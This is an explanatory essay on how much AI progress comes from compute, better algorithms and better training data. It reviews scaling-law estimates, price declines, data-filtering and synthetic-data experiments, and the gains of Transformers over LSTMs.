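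The table could make models with a lot of stored knowledge cheaper to run. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the entries before the network needs them. The table can therefore be kept in the computer's ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on its AI chips. Doing this with a table of 100 billion parameters slowed the system by less than 3%. So even if rare facts can't be compressed, storing them may not require expensive hardware.

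Engram's network and table are trained together, so it is not quite a cognitive core with a reference library. Nobody has shown that the network could work without the table or with a different one. The table also stores associations with short strings of tokens, which are simpler than most of what we would call knowledge. Retrieving whole documents is closer to what Karpathy has in mind. In the example from Davidson and colleagues, retrieval helped as much as a 43-fold increase in training compute, but the models that use it already contain a lot of knowledge.

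### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would need models that differ only in how much they know. Researchers could have a large model rewrite a full training set into several versions, each with fewer facts than the one before. These might range from a version missing only obscure dates and names to one missing most of science, history and geography. Each would keep the arguments, proofs and worked problems as far as possible, with invented details replacing the real ones. The researchers would then train models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters on every version, using the same number of tokens, and give them all the same search tool to look up the missing facts.

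The experiment would need two kinds of test. One would set problems in an invented field, with all the necessary facts on a single page. If Karpathy is right, the less knowledgeable models should do about as well as the others until the rewriting starts to remove basic knowledge. If reasoning rests on remembered cases, scores should fall steadily as the cases are removed. The other test would use real tasks, such as finding out why a machine has failed. A model that did well in the invented field but badly on real tasks could reason but would not know what to look up. Comparing models of different sizes would show whether small ones also lack the broad concepts that Goedecke thinks reasoning may need.

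The version of the training text that keeps all its facts would have to go through the same rewriting. Text from a strong model may teach reasoning better than the original does, so otherwise the less knowledgeable models would have an unfair advantage.

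## How much past progress came from compute and how much from the rest

Researchers measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement that extra compute would have produced with the old methods, and call the remainder software progress. They use this indirect method because nobody can rerun the past decade of AI with new methods on old chips.

Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scored 40 on some test in 2022, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scored 60 in 2024. If the 2022 methods gained 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute accounts for 10 of the 20 points. The old methods would have needed another tenfold increase to gain the rest, so software produced a compute-equivalent gain of 10 in two years, or about 3.2 a year. But if a tenfold increase added 15 points, only 5 points are left for software, and its compute-equivalent gain over the two years is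 about 2.2. The estimate depends heavily on how many points extra compute adds, which is hard to measure.

Economists have long estimated productivity growth in the same way. They take the growth of output, subtract the part they attribute to extra machinery and labour, and credit the rest to productivity. Robert Solow calculated in 1957 that this remainder accounted for seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949. But it also contained whatever economists had failed to measure, such as workers' better schooling, and Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Later economists reduced the remainder by measuring more inputs.

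Estimates of software progress in AI have the same weakness. Besides better algorithms and data, the remainder includes any compute the researchers didn't know about, and skill at the test itself that is useless elsewhere.

### Early estimates

Katja Grace made an early comparison of gains from algorithms and hardware in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI. The fields included chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50–100% as large as those from hardware, though much of the data was noisy.

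In some fields, researchers can run new software on old computers and old software on new ones. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment on programs that solve logic puzzles with many conditions. Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many puzzles as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Twenty years of better software therefore helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

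Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did something similar for image recognition in 2020. They reimplemented popular models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Because this method holds performance fixed, it requires no assumption about how much extra compute improves performance. However, it covers only one level of performance, which was no longer impressive by 2019. Epoch AI later used a statistical model to divide up the whole improvement in image classification, attributing about 45% to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data.

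### A scaling law that changes with time

For language models, the best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. They collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which software makes every parameter and every token more useful each year:

L = A/(N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))ᵅ + B/(D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))ᵝ

L, N and D are again the loss, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates at which software increases the value of a parameter and of a token are a and b. The main version of the equation leaves out E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate a + b when N and D stay the same. If software doubled the value of a parameter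 every 24 months and the value of a token every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of almost three each year. This estimate is very uncertain. In the version they presented at a conference, the 90% interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, equivalent to anything from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold fall each year.

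If the central trend held from 2014 to 2023, software improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same nine years. In powers of ten, compute grew by about 6 and software contributed the equivalent of 4.3, so compute produced about 58% of the growth in effective compute and software about 42%.

Ho and colleagues got the gain of 22,000 by extending the trend over nine years. No pair of models in the data shows a gain that large, or even one of 10,000. The researchers warn that the number doesn't mean modern methods could make a very small model match a very large one, because some methods help only at certain scales.

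They also divided up the improvement in prediction itself, using Shapley values, a technique from game theory, because each ingredient adds more when the others improve. Suppose a model scores 10, more compute alone would raise this to 20, better software alone to 15, and both together to 40. Compute adds 10 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. Software's is 12.5 by the same method, and the two values add up to the whole 30-point gain.

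By this measure, scaling produced 60–95% of the improvement in language models, and algorithms produced 5–40%. Scaling accounts for 59% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, 81% from the same 2012 network to GPT-3, and 87% from a 2018 transformer to DeepMind's Gopher in 2021. The share from algorithms probably fell because companies began to spend much more on compute, since Ho and colleagues found no sign that software progress slowed after the transformer appeared.

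"Scaling" here covers both larger models and more training text. In the comparison between the 2012 network and GPT-3, about 32 of the 81 percentage points came from additional text. That text took more chips to train on, but it also gave the model more knowledge to absorb, so those points are due to stored knowledge as much as to hardware.

### Whitfill's objection

Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good software in any given year. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is hard to believe and that differences between laboratories could bias the result.

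If the best laboratories also train on the most data, their models will do well for both reasons. The formula includes the amount of data but not the quality of the laboratory, so it attributes the whole advantage to data. It therefore overestimates the effect of extra data and underestimates how much of the improvement over time came from software.

A laboratory with excellent methods might instead use less data, because it is already ahead of its competitors and sees no reason to pay for more, while weaker ones use huge datasets to catch up. Extra data would then look less valuable than it is, and the estimate of software progress would be too high. In Whitfill's simulations, with true progress of 45% a year, the standard method estimated 16.5% when better software went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when it went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The exact figures depend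 on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

One piece of evidence suggests the estimate is too high. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the exponent β, which determines how much extra data helps, is about 0.04. Controlled experiments that vary only model size and data give about 0.37. The estimated exponential rate of software progress is inversely proportional to β, so using the experimental value would cut the rate by a factor of about nine, turning a threefold gain each year into a gain of only 13%.

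Whitfill calls this a first pass. It considers only data and ignores model size, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their sample. A gain of 13% a year is also hard to reconcile with the direct measurements, because it would multiply efficiency by only 2.4 in seven years, while Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain in image recognition. Still, the objection applies to almost every estimate based on models that companies chose to build. The best remedy is to vary the software and compute separately in experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues did, though they found much smaller gains for small models than for large ones.

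### The MIT study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, let software differ between companies. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and used scores on the exam test MMLU-Pro. Their equation is

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

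The log-odds of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a score of 50%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term represents progress that all developers share, the company term represents an advantage one developer has in all its models, and the remainder is whatever is specific to a single model.

We can convert any of these terms into an equivalent increase in compute. Models from the last nine months of the sample scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first year, after allowing for compute and company. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to the power of 0.877 is 7.5, so common progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. This averages about 3.5-fold a year from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate. But the term had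 already reached 0.70 in the middle period, so nearly all the measured progress took place before mid-2024.

Mertens and colleagues then used Shapley values to explain why some models score higher than others. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Company-specific advantages accounted for 14–18%, and common progress for a few per cent. The remainder was 47% in the full sample.

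Common progress may have been important despite its small share, because the shares measure how much each factor explains the differences between models, and compute varied far more than anything else. Models near the top of the range used over 1,300 times as much compute as those near the bottom, while common progress was worth at most a 7.5-fold increase in compute. An improvement that every developer adopted at once would explain almost none of the difference between two models released on the same day, however much it helped both.

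Mertens and colleagues compared two pairs of models to explain growth over time. The table's first column of figures shows the change from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The second compares two small models that each score just over 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. All figures are changes in log-odds, and rounding makes the totals slightly inexact.

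| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Common progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company-specific advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement at the frontier. Below the frontier, better software let a developer reach the same score with a fiftieth of the compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that shared and private techniques mainly improve small models.

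The frontier figure depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. The study relies on an outside estimate that it used 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B. The −1.3 for the particular model could mean that GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient or that this estimate is too high. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of the estimated compute, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the unexplained shortfall would shrink to 0.5. Compute would still be the largest item. It was also the largest when the researchers removed every model whose compute figure came from the same source.

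The fiftyfold saving has a similar problem. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The retraining took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is close to the study's figure for the whole model, so the study evidently left out the compute used to train the larger original. Part of the apparent improvement in software therefore comes from that earlier compute.

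The evidence for a "secret sauce" is also weaker for the leading laboratories than the title suggests. Microsoft appears to get 60 times as much from its compute as small developers do, but the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that they may have no advantage. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Among the major developers, the model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its compute as the model at the 10th, after adjusting for company and release period.

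Comparing models from the same company removes part of Whitfill's problem, because a company whose models are consistently better no longer distorts the estimate of compute's value. But a company may still spend more on the models it expects to do well, and the equation can't correct for that.

### Newer estimates

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, raised his estimate in a review for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is that software now cuts the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 paper left out. He called Whitfill's argument potentially devastating for that paper, but thought it unlikely that several different methods would all find rapid progress by coincidence.

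As a check, Ho compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on the MMLU exam. He uses the way MMLU scores rise with compute to work out a gain of 2–5 times a year.

Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year. It fits a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute so far. The result measures how quickly others can repeat an achievement, which should be easier than achieving it first. The first model to reach a new level may have used compute wastefully, and later developers can train on its answers.

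The method can also give very wrong estimates when it is based on few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched its performance with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Efficiency did not improve nearly that fast. The two companies had used very different amounts of compute to train similar models.

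The range matters a great deal for how we divide the credit. Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year gives these shares of the growth in effective compute:

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from software |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 30% |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 41% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59% |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 71% |

Ho's 80% interval therefore allows either compute or software to be responsible for most of the recent growth. Algorithmic progress can also be defined in different ways. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) asks whether to measure it by the extra compute old software would need to match new results, or by the compute new software would save in matching old results. The two measures agree only if the gain from new software is the same at every scale.

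### Why prices fall at a different rate

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of using AI to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

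The decline was 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It was fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, at about 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. Epoch AI earlier found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

It would be a mistake to treat these figures as rates of software progress. The price of an answer is roughly

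2 × active parameters × tokens produced × cost per FLOP × the seller's mark-up

Training compute doesn't appear in this formula, although companies may raise the mark-up to recover what they spent on it. Cheaper chips lower the cost per FLOP, and competition lowers the mark-up. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when a model reaches a new level, which would help explain the rapid early fall.

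Prices and training compute can even move in opposite directions. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla, which has 70 billion, if it trained on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take about 30% more compute, but each token would cost half as much to produce. Without any new algorithm, this would count as a twofold improvement when measured by price but a step backwards when measured by training compute.

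In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate how much of the fall in AI prices came from software. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, because any company can offer them and competition should keep the mark-up small. After they divided by the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year.

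This happens to match Ho and colleagues' figure for training compute, but it measures the cost of running a model, not training one. It is also another remainder, so if companies offering open models began to accept lower profits or sell at a loss during those months, the calculation would count the resulting price drop as better software.

Although it became cheaper to reach any given score, the cost of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed, progress on GPQA Diamond was only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software engineering.

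Accounts based on training compute miss this extra spending and count the gains from longer reasoning as software progress. Mertens and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out reasoning models. When they added ten back, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier, but its share fell.

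## Whether the rest is better algorithms or better data

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If better software cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold every year, DeepSeek's methods would have been about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds this hard to believe, because the two models' algorithms do not differ that much. Both are transformers trained to predict text, although DeepSeek-V3 adds a mixture of experts and other refinements. Ho suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress came from better training data.

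Ho says the best argument for this view comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who wrote in 2025 that forecasters should treat data as a separate ingredient. Millidge could name few changes in learning methods that had made a large difference, the main one being reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. By his account, Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Its developers trained it on more text, including vast amounts of model-written mathematics, code and exam questions.

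Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write problems and show how they solve them. Millidge put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which organise such work, at around $1 billion each. He saw this as a return to the expert systems of the 1980s, except that the experts now supply worked examples instead of rules. If he is right, hand-made knowledge has mattered more to recent progress than one would expect from the failure of Cyc.

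In Millidge's view, some of the measured progress comes from training data that more closely matches the tests. Millidge compared Llama 2 to a child from the jungle sitting an exam, and Qwen3 to a child whose parents have coached it for that exam since birth. The coached child will do much better even if both have the same aptitude. Llama 2 may well know more about subjects the tests don't cover, such as forum posts from 2008.

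Millidge relied on experience rather than measurements, but he proposed a test in which researchers would train old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute. He expected the data to account for most of the gain.

### Training old recipes on new data

In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel published almost exactly this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, his team took a published model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, drew on far more of the web and used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

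The team trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each compute budget. They could not compare losses fairly because the text varied, so they used the average score on ten relatively easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

To find a compute multiplier, they plotted score against compute for the old data and the new. They took the score that the old data reached at 10¹⁹ FLOP, found the smallest budget at which the new data reached it, and divided 10¹⁹ by that budget. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, which means the 2025 data needed about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the score. The gain from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was only 3.7-fold.

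The team also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An equation that gives each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variance in scores. New datasets therefore helped old recipes about as much as new ones.

Even so, multiplying the two separate gains overstates their combined effect. New recipes and new data together gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, while 12 × 3.7 is 44. Switching to the new data first would give a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe would then add only about 1.25-fold. Starting with the recipe would give 3.7-fold, and the data would then add about fourfold. Averaged over the two orders on a logarithmic scale (the Shapley value), data accounts for about 72% of the joint gain.

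This supports Millidge's view for very small models. By the estimate given earlier, the largest runs used less compute than a single training step of Kimi K2 Thinking. Many recipe changes since 2019 were meant to keep large models stable or to let them handle long texts, and the experiment barely measured either benefit. It also left out post-training, the source of much recent progress.

The experiment's range of data was narrow too. Most of the collections are different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of selection, and it did not test the model-written and expert-written material that Millidge emphasised. The choice of benchmarks also mattered. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and program code, did much worse than OpenWebText on these general questions in English, but it might have done better on a test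 of law or programming.

### Filtering and large models

Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) using Common Crawl, the web archive that is the source of most public collections of training text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five filters, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, often repeating the text many times.

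For a model with 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered text never gave results as good as the four looser filters did. For models with 330 million or more, it eventually gave better results than any of the five filters. When Mohri and colleagues added pages with the words in random order, the larger models usually ended up better than without them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together.

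Unfiltered text takes longer to show an advantage when the collection is larger. For a model with a billion parameters, the advantage appeared after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but took about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would beat a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs, which would reach that level in under five years if their compute grew fivefold annually. The prediction is bold because the full collection is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample they tested.

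Filtering should therefore still help today's largest models, but its compute-equivalent gain probably shrinks as budgets grow, so we should not assume that a leading model gets the 12-fold gain from Patel's experiment. False text is a separate problem, because a model trained on many statements that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that claim. Mohri and colleagues found little such text in a brief check of Common Crawl.

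### Byrnes's five kinds of improvement

"Algorithm" and "data" are broad labels. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) sorts improvements to language models into five kinds. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, stresses that he has never trained a language model.

| Kind of improvement | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, better optimisers | Under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
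| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Important, but hard to quantify |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3- to 20-fold for a fixed set-up, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written examples, filtering, distillation | Important, but not quantified |
| New abilities | Reasoning, learning from human feedback, handling images | Not really a matter of efficiency |

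Forecasters can easily count the third kind twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and the larger system uses only 40%. Its engineers then raise this back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms, but a forecaster who counted the new chips at 60% has already included that gain under hardware.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs about $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggested that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8, which multiply to 600.

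Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold, and data accounts for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes chose these factors, rather than measuring them, to see whether his account could explain the total. A factor of 4 for data and 10 for learning algorithms would fit just as well.

Hans Gundlach, whose experiments Byrnes drew on, used better evidence for the algorithmic part in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), which analyses a contest to train a small GPT-2-like model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. All the contestants use the same text, so better data can't explain their progress. Gundlach calculated that compute efficiency had improved by a factor of 1.61 a year since 2019, or about 30-fold in all, far more than the 3.7-fold gain from recipes in Patel's experiment. However, some of the contestants' tricks work only for models of that size.

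Gundlach also used Karpathy's reconstructions of GPT-2 to estimate the effect of data. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark with under 30 billion tokens of modern educational text, while the original probably processed about 100 billion. Gundlach doubts that better text explains the whole difference, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 repeatedly on a small dataset. He attributes only a two- to fourfold gain to the quality of the text and the rest to better data practices, such as collecting more text and repeating it less.

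If we apply Gundlach's distinction to Byrnes's figures, the share of the 100-fold gain attributed to data falls from 45% to between 15% and 30%. The models, costs and scores stay the same, and the share falls only because knowing how much text to use now counts as an algorithm.

### Objections to Byrnes's estimate

Some commenters on Byrnes's post thought he had given algorithms too little credit. One pointed out that Gundlach's earlier experiments had tested six innovations, while the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed many from DeepSeek and Moonshot, including multi-token prediction, better ways of sharing work among a model's experts, and the Muon optimiser, which the commenter estimated gives a twofold gain by itself. Byrnes first estimated the gain from core algorithms at three- to fivefold, then raised it to tenfold after such comments. Gundlach and colleagues had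 surveyed the innovations they did not test and estimated that together these gave less than a tenfold gain for small amounts of compute, but they covered only the years to 2023.

The same commenter offered DeepMind's Gopher as an example of a large gain from algorithms. Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison can't show whether algorithms or data helped, because DeepMind used its own methods and its own data. We would need to train Gopher's architecture on the other models' text to find out.

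### Distillation and rewritten text

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, with 3% of BERT's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency if BERT's own training is left out, but BERT had to be trained first, and the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute.

Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. A commenter objected that distillation should produce a single gain when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that the teacher models keep improving, so a 40-billion-parameter student of a newer teacher might do as well as a 100-billion-parameter student of an older one. The price of a given score would then keep falling, and a forecaster would credit software for gains that came partly from the compute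 spent on larger teachers.

Distillation probably doesn't explain all the measured progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) excludes distilled models to avoid this effect and still gives central estimates of four- to eightfold progress a year.

Synthetic text is harder to classify. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model rephrase web pages and trained other models on mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text. With enough data, models trained on one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training on rephrased pages alone was no faster, and training on model-written textbooks alone was notably worse. Kang and colleagues did not count the compute used for rephrasing.

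Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, did count it, with the formula

total compute = 6ND + 4N′RD

N and D refer to the new model, N′ is the size of the rewriting model, and R is the share of the text it rewrites. The 4 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter to read each token and 2 to write its replacement. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrites a third of the text for one with 22 billion, the rewriting adds less than 2% to the training compute. If a model of the same size as the new one rewrites all the text, the rewriting adds two-thirds.

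Roberts and colleagues used the formula in two experiments that belong in different categories. In one, an existing model rewrote web pages to train a new one. The rewriter's developers had trained it on good collections of mathematics and code, which the web pages lacked. Training only on rewritten text greatly improved the new model's predictions on mathematics and programming, and much of the improvement probably came from knowledge the rewriter passed on. The formula also leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, which was about ten times what the new model used.

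In the other experiment, the rewriter was as large as the new model and had learned from the same 5 billion tokens. Its only outside help was 1,000 sample rewrites from a stronger model, which showed it what to do. Rewriting still beat the best result from the original text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. The rewriter had almost no new knowledge to pass on, so this gain counts as algorithmic. It used compute to put the same information into a more useful form. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) likewise concludes that such rewriting will probably help if there is enough compute.

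### Reinforcement learning

One of Byrnes's commenters counts AlphaGo Zero as purely algorithmic progress, because its training games were themselves the output of an algorithm.

Training a language model to reason usually requires people to supply problems and programs that check the answers. The problems and checking programs look like data, while the training procedure is an algorithm and the model's attempts use compute. Millidge adds that this training only began to work once pretrained models could sometimes solve the problems, and he attributes that ability partly to data too.

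Suppose a model scores 40 on a mathematics test. A training procedure and a collection of problems together raise the score to 70, but neither would help alone. Shapley values give each 15 of the 30 points gained, so data gets half the credit. If we count the problems and their checkers as separate data ingredients, and the model needs both to improve, each of the three ingredients gets 10 points and data gets two-thirds of the credit.

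We can still measure the effect of adding or removing one ingredient. But a claim that data produced 60% of software progress means little without a list of what counts as data.

### If human-written text runs short

The distinction matters for forecasts mainly because some sources of better data could run out. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes high-quality web text as already too scarce for modern training budgets. Developers can choose more carefully from a fixed archive, but each improvement in selection leaves less to gain from the next.

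On Patel's figures, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes about five years if recipes and data keep improving together at 1.57-fold a year, and almost eleven if data stops improving and recipes continue at their own rate of 1.24-fold. At the 1.61-fold rate that Gundlach found with fixed text, the same gain would take just under five years without any better data. These rates come from small models, so the difference between them is more informative than the number of years each implies.

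Rewriting could let developers get more training value from existing text. If most of the gain from data comes from methods like this, a shortage of new human writing need not stop progress, though developers will need more compute to compensate. The best evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, and we don't yet know how much more developers could get from a much larger collection by rewriting it.

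Expert-written material has a different limit, which is the quality of the best human work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that developers have improved data mostly by collecting skill that people already had. Once the data matches the best human work, AI systems will have to produce anything better themselves, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems with checkable answers. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it. It also concedes that data in many fields is already close to this level, so the slowdown may be small if progress in those fields has not slowed.

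For many jobs, nobody has recorded how people do the work. There are plenty of finished financial models online, for example, but few records of an analyst building one step by step. A filter can't find records that don't exist, and a rewriter can't reliably describe work that is missing from its training data. Forethought calculates that a thousand people recording their screens for four months would supply about 300 years of experience of a job, if their employers agreed to share the recordings.

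## Whether better algorithms need more hardware to pay off

Filtering the training text probably saves a smaller share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. Some better algorithms save a larger share as the run grows. Effective compute doesn't capture either effect, because it multiplies training compute by the same factor at every scale.

On a plot of reducible loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, a scaling law is a roughly straight line sloping downwards. An improvement that always saves the same factor of compute moves the whole line to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the compute-equivalent gain. If the new line is also steeper, that distance grows with compute.

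In the example below, the slope of the line is −0.067 for the old method and −0.093 for the new one. The reducible loss falls by 14% from each row to the next, which takes ten times as much compute with the old method but only 5.3 times as much with the new one.

| Reducible loss (first row = 1) | FLOP with the old method | FLOP with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 10 |
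| 0.86 | 10¹⁹ | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 19 |
| 0.73 | 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 36 |
| 0.63 | 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 69 |
| 0.54 | 10²² | 7.6 × 10¹⁹ | 131 |

The gain rises from 10 to 131 between the first row and the last, even though nobody invents anything new along the way. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a forecaster who ignores the slopes would mistake one change of method, followed by larger and larger training runs, for years of algorithmic progress. The starting gain of 10 is made up, but the slopes come from Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with an older kind of network.

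### Transformers against LSTMs

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most parts made little difference. A newer activation function gave a 1.17-fold gain, a newer way of marking each token's position gave 1.44-fold, and a change in where the network rescales its numbers gave 1.87-fold.

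They also compared the modern Transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. In this comparison, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9. To explain the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues compare replacing a single part to putting a Ford Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

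A 7.9-fold gain is far short of 22,000, so they looked at whether the gain grows with scale. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5, so the gain from changing the architecture grew with scale. By contrast, updating four older parts of a Transformer gave about the same small gain at every scale they tested.

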